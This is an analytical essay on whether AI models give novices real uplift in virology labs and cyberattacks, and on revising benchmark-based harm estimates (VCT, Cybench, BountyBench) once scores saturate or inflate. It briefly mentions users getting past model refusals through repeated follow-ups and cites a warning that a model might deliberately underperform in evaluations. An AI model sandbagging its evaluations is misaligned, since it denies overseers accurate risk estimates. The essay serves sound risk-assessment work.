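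AI showed the clearest benefit in cell culture. People with AI succeeded about six days sooner on average, though the difference in success rates was just short of statistical significance (*P* = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without it, a significant difference (*P* = 0.025). Because several tasks were compared, one result at that level could still be due to chance.

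Multiplying the success rates for each step of an attack can underestimate the chance of completing all of them. In the table, the product of the three core success rates is about 2% with AI and 1.2% without it, but 5.2% and 6.6% of participants, respectively, actually finished. One reason is that participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production. Another is probably that the same able people did well throughout. Each factor should therefore be the success rate among people who completed the earlier steps, rather than among everyone who started.

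### Novices at a computer

AI helped novices much more with written and programming tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, researchers from Scale AI and SecureBio gave novices difficult problems from eight sets of biology tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific background took the written tests, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience, typically did one programming task each.

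With AI, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a large effect equal to a factor of about 3.5. The headline result, repeated in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, is that they were 4.16 times as accurate, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds. On VCT, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with AI, above the virologists' average of about 22%.

The laboratory result looks small beside this, even on the same scale. AI helped most clearly with cell culture, where the odds ratio was about 1.8. Odds are more suitable than success rates here because more than half of the internet-only group succeeded at cell culture, so no amount of help could have doubled their success rate.

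The Scale AI and SecureBio participants were answering benchmark questions, so their results show that beginners can get much of a model's knowledge into their answers, but not whether correct answers are useful in a laboratory. AI did not improve scores on one long virology task, where the group with AI scored 53% and the group without it scored 58%. The researchers think that giving everyone the key scientific paper for that task spared participants a literature search, which is one of the things AI is good at.

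Writing a plan for an experiment is closer to laboratory work than answering test questions. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AISI found AI makes non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus from scratch. AISI's internal studies also found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI. That is compatible with the Active Site trial, in which some novices succeeded at every task in both groups.

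An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory suggested a larger effect. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to insert DNA into bacteria and get the bacteria to produce proinsulin, the precursor of insulin. Three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would still occur about one time in four.

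Each person could try twice, and four of the five with AI eventually succeeded. The paper reports three of five for the other group, but the successes it describes add up to two. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, which would tend to hide a difference between the groups. Romero-Severson and colleagues present the study as a test of method, and it is too small to support or contradict the Active Site estimate.

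### Why high scores helped so little

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how people gain from practice and from watching others. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that they needed to see techniques as well as read about them. But cell culture, which relies on sterile technique and on judging the health of cells by eye, was much easier for beginners than the researchers had expected. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest path to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, and that biosecurity professionals may rely too much on attackers' inexperience.

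The models also gave bad advice. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published a new analysis of the participants' conversations and notebooks, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). It examined the step in the cloning task where participants had to choose the right DNA fragments from a set of 17. This step involves comparing sequences, which requires no manual skill and should suit a language model.

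Of the 60 people with AI who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having requested the right ones. Many of them had asked for several fragments, only some of which were right. The notebooks show that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more used the wrong method of assembly. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 did. The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore 41% (12 of 29), compared with the 21% (12 of 56) implied by the original count.

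This weakens the case that poor manual skill was the main obstacle, though 41% may overstate the group's ability. People who picked the right fragments were probably more careful or more able than the rest, who might have failed at the bench even with the right DNA. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell.

A model can outscore most virologists on the VCT and still give bad advice. OpenAI's o3 got more than half of the questions wrong. Virologists did worse, but they have some chance of noticing a wrong answer when they read one. At Los Alamos, an earlier version of the set-up, with voice and video, often produced instructions to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. A beginner can spot that mistake, but few would spot a wrong DNA fragment.

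Participants may also have used the models badly. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image, although a photograph of sick cells might have got them better advice. Over eight weeks, people in the AI group used anywhere from almost no tokens to 1.4 million. Heavier users were no more likely to succeed at cell culture, but some may have asked more because they were struggling.

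The computer-based study provides better evidence that novices don't use all of a model's ability. On a molecular biology test, models working alone scored 49.2% and novices with AI scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better on these tests, but in the laboratory, deferring to a model could lead someone to work for weeks with the wrong DNA.

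Hong and colleagues also point to how benchmark questions are written. Experts write them in technical language and have already decided what to ask. A beginner with a dish of dying cells has to work out which details matter and describe them before a model can help. If this is the main problem, AI should help trained biologists more than novices. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial that tests this, and such a trial would be harder to run than one with novices because experts are harder to recruit.

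Finally, this trial had low statistical power, so part of the apparent gap may be due to chance. The true effect on a typical task could be close to zero or well above two.

None of these explanations requires contamination. The trial could have had the same result even if the models had earned every point on VCT through real knowledge of virology. The result is evidence that VCT never measured how much a model helps a beginner in a laboratory, rather than evidence that VCT has stopped measuring something it used to measure.

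A model can also do better in the laboratory than in a simulated test. *ABC-Bench* reports three real experiments in which a model wrote the instructions for a laboratory robot to join pieces of DNA. All three worked, a better record than the model had in simulation. In the simulated test, the model did not always check its own work. For the real runs, the researchers showed it each error message until the instructions ran, and it usually fixed the problem at once.

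Three successes are too few to establish a high success rate, since a method that works half the time would succeed three times in a row one time in eight. But the case suggests that an automated test can understate ability when it leaves out feedback a real user would give, and that robots could take over some of the manual work that hindered the novices.

### Has the gap in biology changed?

Models have improved since the trial. SecureBio tested pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and found that they exceeded all the human expert scores on its static tests. Results on its tests for agents were strong but less conclusive. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the novices and handle badly written questions better. If these improvements carry over to real use, the models' practical value has risen along with their scores.

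However, nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models. There is also no laboratory trial to compare with the recent gains that Ellison and colleagues found on hard benchmark tasks. An analyst can therefore say that VCT overstated the help a novice got in 2025, but not whether the overstatement has since grown or shrunk.

Writing for METR, which evaluates AI models, one of the people who ran the Active Site trial proposes about two such trials a year to validate the benchmarks that developers use in between. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million to develop VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Skilled staff are harder to find than money, and the project took four people more than a year. Companies released four new frontier models while the trial was running.

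Regular trials would also need to be bigger. Suppose a second trial were as precise as the first, which had an estimate of 1.42 and an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. On a logarithmic scale, the standard error of each estimate is about 0.32, so the standard error of the difference between them is √2 × 0.32, or about 0.46. The second estimate would have to reach roughly 3.5 for researchers to rule out chance as the reason for the change. Two trials of this size would probably not confirm a rise from 1.4 to 2.5, even though such a rise would worry biosecurity experts a good deal.

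The METR essay also warns that trials may understate what a model can do in the world, because people were still learning how to use AI in 2025 and it can take months to build tools that make a new model more useful. The trial may also overstate what a model can do, because participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory with materials the researchers had already bought, whereas an attacker would have to obtain both.

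### People attacking networks with AI

AISI commissioned the research organisation RAND to run a comparable trial for hacking, which took place between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 157 people of different skill levels took part, half with AI and half without. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants worked through three attack chains, each a sequence of steps covering an operation from start to end.

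AI generally had no statistically significant effect on whether people completed a whole chain. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with technical skills. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains with or without AI. AI helped novices most on the first questions of a chain. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave novices basic skills and the motivation to continue, more than a steady advantage at every step.

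Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, although this difference was not significant either. Comparing only finishers may understate the gain in speed, because AI may enable weaker participants to finish, and they would be slower than the few strong ones who finish without it.

These results are similar to those in biology. AI models from 2025 helped people get started, but any effect on complete operations was too small or too variable to detect. The hacking test was harder in one respect, because its participants had to deal with safeguards. Half of those with AI were refused at least once, and 40% of that half needed three or more follow-ups. The experts who used Cybench results to estimate the chance of creating malware had assumed an attacker who faced no safeguards.

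A model can solve a self-contained puzzle without having seen the answer in training and still be of limited use to someone who has to sustain an operation over many steps. Contamination is therefore again not needed to explain the gap between benchmark scores and real operations.

### Cybench reaches its ceiling

While RAND was collecting these results, new models were reaching perfect or near-perfect scores on Cybench. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, gives Cybench success rates of 89% for Claude Opus 4.5, 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 100% for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The online summary *Section 3* reproduces these figures.

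According to AI World, Anthropic had already declared Cybench saturated before it published the Mythos Preview card in April 2026. In the earlier card for Claude Opus 4.6, it described the benchmark as "no longer useful for tracking capability progression". AI World reports that the earlier model scored about 100% within 30 attempts, whereas the summary gives 100% for single attempts. Allowing more attempts raises a score that is below 100%, but it makes no difference for a model that succeeds every time.

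A model can also get a perfect score on 35 puzzles and still fail on others of the same type. A model that solves 92% of all such puzzles would have about a one in twenty chance of solving every puzzle in a random set of 35. Repeated runs of the same 35 don't test the model on any others.

The stronger evidence of skill comes from software that nobody had prepared as a test. AI World reports that Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws in software that people were using, including a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system and a 17-year-old one in FreeBSD, a related system. A model can't remember or look up the solution to a flaw that nobody has published, and this software has no answer options or accidentally exposed flags to help it.

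Reports of these discoveries do not give the number of failed searches or the amount of human help, so readers cannot calculate a success rate to compare with a Cybench score. Developers also have an interest in publicising impressive finds. Finding a flaw is only one part of an attack, which may also require a working exploit, access to the right network and the ability to avoid detection. The simulated corporate network that Mythos Preview broke into covers more of these parts, but under conditions the testers controlled.

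Overall, the evidence is still strong that real hacking ability grew a great deal between 2024 and 2026. Cybench scores rose along with ability, from 17.5% to the maximum of 100%. Some of that increase may have come from memorized solutions. But memorization can't explain the discovery of new flaws, so it is not credible that scores rose mostly without a real gain in ability.

It is harder to tell whether a point on Cybench represented as much real skill in 2026 as in 2024. That would require the same real-world measurement of several models from that period, which nobody made. Counts of discovered flaws can't replace it, because they depend on how much money and time a developer spends searching.

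### Equal scores, different skill

When several models score close to a benchmark's maximum, an analyst can mistake them for equals. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, this happened with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Many of the benchmarks people first used to compare them were nearly saturated, so their scores were similar even though the April version of Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits.

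Some of the published results were also confusing because they came from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5. The comparison changed after AISI and others tested the April version, which Anthropic gave to outside partners. A score can therefore mislead when it comes from a different version of the model, even if the benchmark works perfectly.

Developers have responded by moving to harder tests, many based on real software. CyberGym, for example, has 1,507 tasks, so it also allows much finer comparisons than the 35 puzzles from Cybench. In a later system card, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on almost all the document's cyber tests, including OSS-Fuzz and Firefox 147.

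The new tests can rank models again, but they do not measure how much the models help an attacker. Participants in the RAND trial used models from 2025, while the most impressive results of 2026 come from agents that do most of the technical work themselves. Such an agent might remove the bottleneck that held participants back, because its user would not have to understand each step. But it might still fail where an operation requires patience, judgement about the target and recovery from mistakes. RAND could find out by repeating the trial with the same attack chains and current models. The harder chains would be especially informative, because almost nobody completed them the first time.

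## What happens to harm probabilities elicited before the score changed meaning

When cybersecurity experts attached harm probabilities to Cybench tasks in early 2025, no model was close to solving the whole benchmark. Most of the people who estimated epidemic risk given a VCT result expected that result only after 2030. Models have now reached both, but they may differ from the models the experts had in mind.

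### Why an old estimate may no longer apply

The argument for revising the estimates has four steps:

1. Experts attach a probability of harm to a score because they take the score as a sign of skill. Capturing a practice flag harms nobody.
2. Their estimate therefore includes an assumption about how reliable the sign is, meaning how often a model with that score has the skill.
3. The score has since become a less reliable sign, because more models reach it without the skill.
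4. The old estimate is therefore about the kind of model that used to earn the score, and an analyst who applies it to a new model is answering a different question.

The instructions given to experts support the claim that they treat scores as signs of skill. In SaferAI's general method, Murray and colleagues encourage experts to infer what broader capabilities a model would have if it could solve every task up to a given difficulty. They define a model's hardest task as one it solves more than nine times out of ten, while mostly failing at anything harder. An expert can picture such a model quite easily, because its ability has a definite ceiling. A model that has memorised the solutions to a few very hard tasks but struggles with moderate ones doesn't match that description, and the hardest task it completes is a poor guide to what else it can do.

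Murray and colleagues also advise against basing a mapping on a benchmark that the best models have saturated, and they list training on benchmark data as one possible cause of saturation. The best models had not saturated Cybench in 2025, but they have now. An analyst with an existing Cybench mapping needs a way to work out how wrong it has become.

### Splitting the estimate into two factors

Let *k* stand for a level of the target skill and *s* for a score. The probability of harm given the score is an average over the skill levels that a model with that score might have:

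*P*(harm | *s*) = Σ *P*(harm | *k*) × *P*(*k* | *s*).

The first factor is how likely harm is if attackers have a model with skill *k*. The second is how likely a model with score *s* is to have that skill. The formula assumes that once we know a model's skill, also knowing its score wouldn't change our estimate of harm. That seems reasonable for most attacks, since a company's defences work equally well against a model with a high Cybench score and an equally skilled model that nobody has tested.

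When a score becomes inflated, only the second factor needs to change, because a criminal with a skilled model is as dangerous as before, even if many unskilled models now reach the same score.

In this invented example, models either have the dangerous skill or lack it. Of 300 models, 100 have it. Attackers succeed 55% of the time with a skilled model and 30% with an unskilled one. A model passes the benchmark if it scores above a fixed threshold. When the experts give their estimate, 90% of skilled models and 5% of unskilled ones pass. Later, the benchmark's solutions leak, and 45% of unskilled models pass.

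| | Before the leak | After the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled models that pass | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Unskilled models that pass | 10 of 200 | 90 of 200 |
| Share of passing models with the skill | 90% | 50% |
| Attackers' chance of success with a passing model | 52.5% | 42.5% |

The original estimate is 0.9 × 55% + 0.1 × 30% = 52.5%. After the leak, it should be 0.5 × 55% + 0.5 × 30% = 42.5%. An analyst who keeps using the old figure overstates the probability of harm from a passing model by ten percentage points.

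The size of the correction depends on how much the skill helps an attacker. The share of passing models that have the skill fell by 40 points, and the skill adds 25 points to the probability of harm, so the correction is 0.4 × 25 = 10 points. If the skill made little difference to attackers, even a badly contaminated benchmark would hardly change the estimate.

An uninformative score is not evidence of safety. If skilled and unskilled models passed equally often, the right probability of harm for a passing model would be the average over all 300 models, 38.3%, not the 30% for attackers with an unskilled model. Someone who decides that a benchmark is worthless and goes back to 30% therefore underestimates the harm instead of overestimating it.

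The leak doesn't change that 38.3% average, because it makes none of the models more or less skilled. But an analyst who applied the old mapping to all 300 models would now get an average of 44%, since 180 models, rather than 100, would receive the high estimate. A regulator tracking total risk this way would see it rise even though what attackers could do hadn't changed.

### Several steps that depend on one benchmark

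Analysts often use the same benchmark to estimate more than one step of an attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks, ranging from an amateur altering invoices to a state stealing weapons designs. Almost every quantity that AI might affect depends on one of two benchmarks, Cybench or BountyBench (a set of real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them). Nine human experts supplied the estimates for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small business, and a language model simulated the experts for the others.

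Murray and colleagues calculate the probability that an attack succeeds by multiplying the probabilities of its steps, *P*(*s*ᵢ | *s*ᵢ₋₁, *B*), where *s*ᵢ is success at one step, *s*ᵢ₋₁ is success at the step before, and *B* is the benchmark result. An inflated score can therefore affect several of the probabilities being multiplied.

In the invented example, suppose each step of an attack succeeds 55% of the time with a skilled model and 30% of the time with an unskilled one. The table shows the probability of completing the whole attack with a model that passes the benchmark.

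| Steps in the attack | Before the leak | After the leak | After the leak, if each step is corrected separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 42.5% | 42.5% |
| 2 | 28.1% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| 4 | 8.3% | 5.0% | 3.3% |

The old figure is too high by a factor of about 1.2 for a single step and by a factor of 1.7 for four steps. Lowering each step's probability to 42.5% and multiplying overcorrects, giving 3.3% for four steps when the right answer is 5.0%.

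It goes too far because all the steps depend on the same model. If attackers have completed the first step, the model they used is more likely to be a skilled one, so their chance at the second step is about 46%, not 42.5%. The analyst should calculate the probability of the whole attack for each level of skill and only then average over the levels:

*P*(attack | *s*) = Σ *P*(*k* | *s*) × *p*₁(*k*) × *p*₂(*k*) × … × *p*ₙ(*k*).

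Murray and colleagues asked experts to assume success at the previous step, which can account for the connection between steps in the original estimates. They also argue that making every step depend on the benchmark score helps account for this connection. It does, as long as the score identifies which models have the skill. Once models with and without the skill get the same score, the score accounts for less of the connection, and anyone revising the estimates has to add the missing part back.

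Errors of this kind also do not cancel out across scenarios, because the nine attack models are built on only two benchmarks and so are not independent checks. In their paper on the general method, Murray and colleagues say that their results assume accurate evaluations. They warn that every risk estimate would be too low if evaluators failed to draw out a model's full ability or the model deliberately underperformed. An inflated score would likewise shift the estimates together, but make them too high.

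The discussion above assumes that people rely on the estimates. Murray and colleagues do not currently recommend using their exact numbers for decisions, and they acknowledge that no objectively verifiable data connect a benchmark score to any of the quantities in their models.

### Experts who had already discounted the score

The argument for revision assumes that the experts trusted the score more than we now should. Some of them may not have.

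Two experts might both estimate that attackers succeed 52.5% of the time with a model that passes the benchmark. One thinks 90% of passing models have the skill and attackers succeed 55% of the time with a skilled model. The other thinks only half of passing models have the skill, but attackers succeed 75% of the time with a skilled model. Both put success with an unskilled model at 30%. If it turns out that half of passing models have the skill, the first expert should lower the estimate to 42.5%, and the second should keep it at 52.5%.

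In practice, analysts can't tell which kind of expert gave an estimate, because the organisers collected only the final probability. The written reasons help a little. In the malware study, the sceptical Group B doubted *P*(*k* | *s*) because puzzles are tidier than real work, and *P*(harm | *k*) because few criminals use language models well. Group B's highest estimate, 38%, was not far above the 25% baseline, so correcting for the score's changed meaning could not lower it much.

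Murray and colleagues report that their simulated experts, played by a language model, rated models that saturate Cybench as considerably less useful to attackers than the human experts did, because Cybench contains only CTF puzzles.

Still, someone in Group B could have doubted that the puzzles resemble real networks, and given 38%, while assuming that the model had worked out every solution itself. Learning about memorised solutions should lower that person's estimate somewhat, but by less than it lowers the estimate of someone in Group A, who finished at 70% or more.

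Organisers could avoid this problem in future by asking experts separately how likely a model with this score is to have the skill, and how likely the attack is to succeed with and without that skill. A later analyst could then replace the first answer and keep the others. This would add to the experts' workload, which was already heavy. In the ransomware scenario, each of the nine experts gave 50 estimates with ranges and reasons, then revised them after a discussion.

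### Questions about ability

Score inflation can't affect an estimate that never depended on a score. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary of the 2025 epidemic survey, describes one question that depended on a score and one that didn't. The VCT question was about a test result, while the influenza question assumed that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make the virus. Leaked test questions can't make that assumption true, so the median expert's estimate of 1.25% means the same today as it did then, although it is difficult to find out whether the assumption holds.

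The malware study falls somewhere between the two. Murray and colleagues asked experts to assume that a given task was "the hardest task that the LLM can solve". An expert might reasonably have taken "can solve" to mean "can work out". On that reading, a model that copies the flag from a web page doesn't meet the condition, and the expert's estimate is as good as it was before. The analyst is wrong to treat a captured flag as proof that the model can solve the task.

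The analyst does much the same calculation on either reading, since someone has to estimate how many models with that score have the ability. But under the "can work out" reading, the analyst has no reason to go back to the experts, because evaluators can determine whether the model has the ability by examining how it got its flags.

### When cutting the estimate understates the danger

The worked example kept the number of skilled models at 100 while the solutions leaked. In reality, that number has probably grown too, which pushes the estimate back up.

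Suppose that 200 of the 300 models have the skill after the leak, and that 180 of them pass, along with 45 of the 100 unskilled models. Then 80% of passing models have the skill, and the correct harm probability for a passing model is 50%, close to the original 52.5%. If 82% of all models had the skill, the original figure would be correct, even though 45% of unskilled models would still pass.

The estimate could even be too low. The experts pictured a model that could just manage the hardest task, but a much better model would get the same maximum score. Suppose that a fifth of the models with top scores are unskilled and attackers using them succeed 30% of the time. Another two fifths are as skilled as the experts imagined, with a success rate of 55%, and the remaining two fifths are much better, with a success rate of 80%. The average is 0.2 × 30% + 0.4 × 55% + 0.4 × 80% = 60%, which is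 higher than the old estimate of 52.5% even though some of the models have inflated scores.

For an individual model, an analyst should also use other evidence of its skill. Claude Mythos Preview found previously unpublished flaws in real software, and this direct evidence outweighs the doubt about its score. It would therefore be a mistake to lower the model's 40–65% because CTF scores in general have become less reliable.

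Biology has no such direct evidence for the newest models. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that models' laboratory advice had improved by 2026, which is a reason not to apply a discount calculated for 2025 models to models from late 2026.

The other factor, *P*(harm | *k*), can also change. Attackers learn to use models better, and defenders patch their systems. These changes are unrelated to inflation, but anyone who revises an old estimate has to consider them. For some quantities, skill may hardly matter. In discussions of the ransomware scenario, some experts argued that the main barrier to joining a ransomware operation is not technical. LockBit, for example, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin.

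### How forecasters revised their estimates after the trial

The Active Site trial gave forecasters a rare chance to check their expectations against measurements of real skill. Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues asked 77 people (30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists) what share of each group in the trial would complete all three core laboratory tasks. The table gives the median forecasts.

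| | Virologists | Superforecasters | All 77 | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 30% | 8% | 12% | 6.6% |
| AI and internet | 40% | 16% | 27% | 5.2% |

Forecasters thought that AI would more than double beginners' success rate, but it made no detectable difference. They also overestimated how well beginners would do without it. The virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off, and the biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. There were only 17 virologists, however, so the differences between groups could be due to chance.

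People in the trial made a similar mistake. Hong and colleagues asked participants in weeks 2 and 8 how useful AI was. Those without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with it became less convinced that it had.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters for the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Three months later, after learning the trial results, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 who had forecast the trial most accurately, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

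The median forecast for the AI group had been about five times too high, but the risk estimate fell by only a third. One explanation is that most of the risk forecasters had in mind did not depend on beginners using AI. The survey counts accidental releases as human-caused, and a trial of novices provides little evidence about those or about outbreaks that trained biologists could cause. Forecasters also expected AI to improve by 2028, though not by much. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7% for a repeat of the trial with 2026 models and 11% for a repeat in 2030.

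The survey also produced a new mapping, from trial results to risk. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine the trial repeated in 2026 with newer models.

| Share of the AI group that completes the core tasks | Median outbreak risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

Each additional percentage point of success adds a little over 0.02 percentage points of risk. Every group of forecasters gave higher risks for higher success rates, so they evidently considered the trial relevant. Their estimates were much closer together in the second survey, after they had seen the trial results and one another's forecasts.

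The medians aren't fully consistent. In the first survey, the median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group to succeed and put the risk at 0.3%, but in the table a 25% success rate corresponds to a risk of 0.7%. The medians come from different questions and may not come from the same people. People may also give a result more weight when asked to imagine it than when they merely expect it. If so, mappings built from "what if" questions, including the Cybench and VCT mappings, may exaggerate how much any single indicator matters.

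### Two mappings for the same models

The institute surveyed different people about different outcomes each time, so its estimates shouldn't be read as a single series in which the risk rose from 0.3% to 1.5% when AI passed the VCT threshold and then fell to 0.2% after the trial. The 1.5% was also conditional on a test result, while the 0.2% is an overall estimate. The 2026 definition of the outcome added outbreaks that cause at least $1 trillion in damage. A wider definition should give a higher probability, so the starting median of 0.3% in both surveys doesn't show that the two panels agreed.

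The surveys do allow a different comparison, between two estimates for models of the same generation. OpenAI's o3 met the VCT condition and was among the models available to participants in the trial, where 5.2% of the AI group succeeded. For models of o3's generation, the mapping from VCT gives a harm probability of 1.5%, while the mapping from trial results gives about 0.3%, even though the second covers a wider range of outbreaks. This fivefold difference comes from the choice of indicator.

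A more likely explanation than inflated VCT scores is that forecasters in 2025 overestimated how much a model with such a score would help beginners in the laboratory. In the formula, if *k* is the ability to help a beginner in the laboratory, *P*(*k* | *s*) was lower from the start than they believed. The arithmetic of the correction is the same as for a leak, but older estimates are affected differently. An estimate made for earlier models still holds for those models after a leak, whereas it was wrong for them too if the score never measured the skill.

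Parry and colleagues did not report a revised figure for the VCT condition, so the current equivalent of the 1.5% is unknown. METR (2026) reports that the trial led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat. There is no real basis for cutting the 1.5% by a third to match the fall in the overall estimate. The overall estimate includes risks unrelated to AI, which would not fall just because AI had proved less useful than expected.

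### Discounting the score

The easiest remedy is to estimate what the model would have scored without inflation and look up the harm probability for that lower score. An evaluator can do this in a day if results on fresh tasks are available, and the experts' original estimates remain usable.

A small difference in the discount can make a large difference to the answer. The malware mapping depends on the hardest task a model can solve, so an analyst first has to work out which task a percentage score corresponds to. Murray and colleagues did this for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had solved about 20 of the 42 tasks (48%) in Cybench's code repository, by assuming that it had solved the easiest ones.

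The same rule can be applied to a model with a perfect score, using the five tasks from the malware study. Without a discount, the model's level is the hardest of the five, Frog WAF, which ranks 37th of 42 by first solve time. The experts' average probability for it was 58%. With a 10-point discount, the model still covers the first 37 tasks, so its level stays the same. With a 15-point discount, it covers only 35, and the hardest of the five within that range is Unbreakable, with an average of 35%. Raising the discount from 10 to 15 points therefore lowers the probability by 23 points. A smooth curve through the estimates would spread the drop over a wider range, but nobody can currently estimate inflation on Cybench to within five points.

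A flat discount also doesn't account for which tasks leaked. Murray and colleagues rank BountyBench's 47 tasks from easiest to hardest and add up the ranks of the tasks a model has solved. An agent running on o3 solved the tasks ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, for a total of 113. They put it at level 14, equivalent to solving the 14 easiest tasks, whose ranks add up to 105. If the agent had also remembered the solution to the hardest task, its total would have been 160 and its level 17. Remembering the solution to the easiest task would have added one point and left its level at 14. Analysts who want to discount a score should therefore start with the hardest tasks the model solved.

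### Counting only checked solves

Evaluators can instead examine each success and count only those in which the model carried out an attack or validly worked out the answer, as CTF-Abacus does by tracing every flag to its source. The harm probability then depends on whether the model did this, not just on whether it submitted the right flag.

This is better than a discount because it separates models that a discount would treat alike. In the invented example, 90 skilled and 90 unskilled models passed after the leak, and the right figure for any of them was 42.5%. If a check confirms 81 of the skilled models' passes and 10 of the unskilled models' passes, 89% of the 91 confirmed models have the skill, and the right figure for them is about 52%, close to the experts' original estimate. Only about 10% of the 89 rejected models have the skill, and the right figure for them is about 33%, far below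 that estimate.

Checked solves also fit the malware study's question quite well if "can solve" meant "can work out". But the scores the experts knew in early 2025 were unchecked, and some of the flags counted in them may also have been obtained without a real exploit. Checking only the newer models' solves would hold those models to a stricter standard than the older ones, and could understate their danger unless evaluators also check some of the older logs.

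The method has limited uses. It requires complete logs, which companies seldom publish. It works for hacking tasks because an attack leaves a record of commands, which a VCT answer does not. It also doesn't address practice that makes a model good at puzzles and little else, because the model really does solve those puzzles. The method therefore wouldn't reduce the experts' disagreement about whether puzzles resemble real attacks.

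### Using trial results instead

The third remedy is to replace the benchmark score with a trial that measures what people achieve with the model, as in the 2026 survey. Benchmark inflation can't affect the result, and experts no longer have to guess the part that the trial measures.

However, four successes among 77 people in the trial are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 13%. Linear interpolation between the first two points in the forecasters' table gives a risk of roughly 0.5% at a 13% success rate, compared with 0.3% for the actual result. That uncertainty is considerable but much smaller than the fivefold gap between the two mappings.

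A more serious limitation is that the trial involved beginners, so a mapping based on it applies only to beginners. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. METR points out that studies of how AI helps teams of experts would be much harder to run, partly because success at new research is difficult to define. In cybersecurity, Murray and colleagues note that nobody could run a realistic trial in which elite state hackers attack real targets. They also defend benchmarks by arguing that a trial can only measure existing models, whereas experts can estimate the harm from scores that no model has reached yet.

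Companies would still need benchmarks for the models they release between trials. METR considers relying on them acceptable only where a company can reverse the release. If a later trial shows that a model kept on the company's own servers is more dangerous than the company estimated from its scores, the company can tighten the safeguards. It can't recall a model whose weights anyone can download, so underestimating the danger of such a model is much more harmful.

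For hacking, counting checked solves is the best of the three remedies available now, since evaluators already have the logs and the check removes the points that are easiest to dispute. For biology, the trial mapping is the better starting point, but it needs adjusting upwards because models have improved since 2025, and the size of that adjustment is for now a matter of judgement. A discounted score is useful mainly for testing how sensitive a decision is to the size of the discount. If the decision is the same with discounts of 5 and 20 points, the analyst doesn't need to know the true discount.

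Actual attacks could eventually provide another check. One of SaferAI's ransomware models predicts that once AI models saturate BountyBench, each criminal group will carry out substantially more attacks that both encrypt a victim's data and threaten to publish it. Murray and colleagues expect the increase to be large enough that companies tracking cybercrime would notice it. If models saturate the benchmark and no increase follows, then probably the mapping gave probabilities that were too high, the scores were inflated, or defenders kept up. It would be hard to tell which, because models, criminals and defences would all have changed in the meantime.
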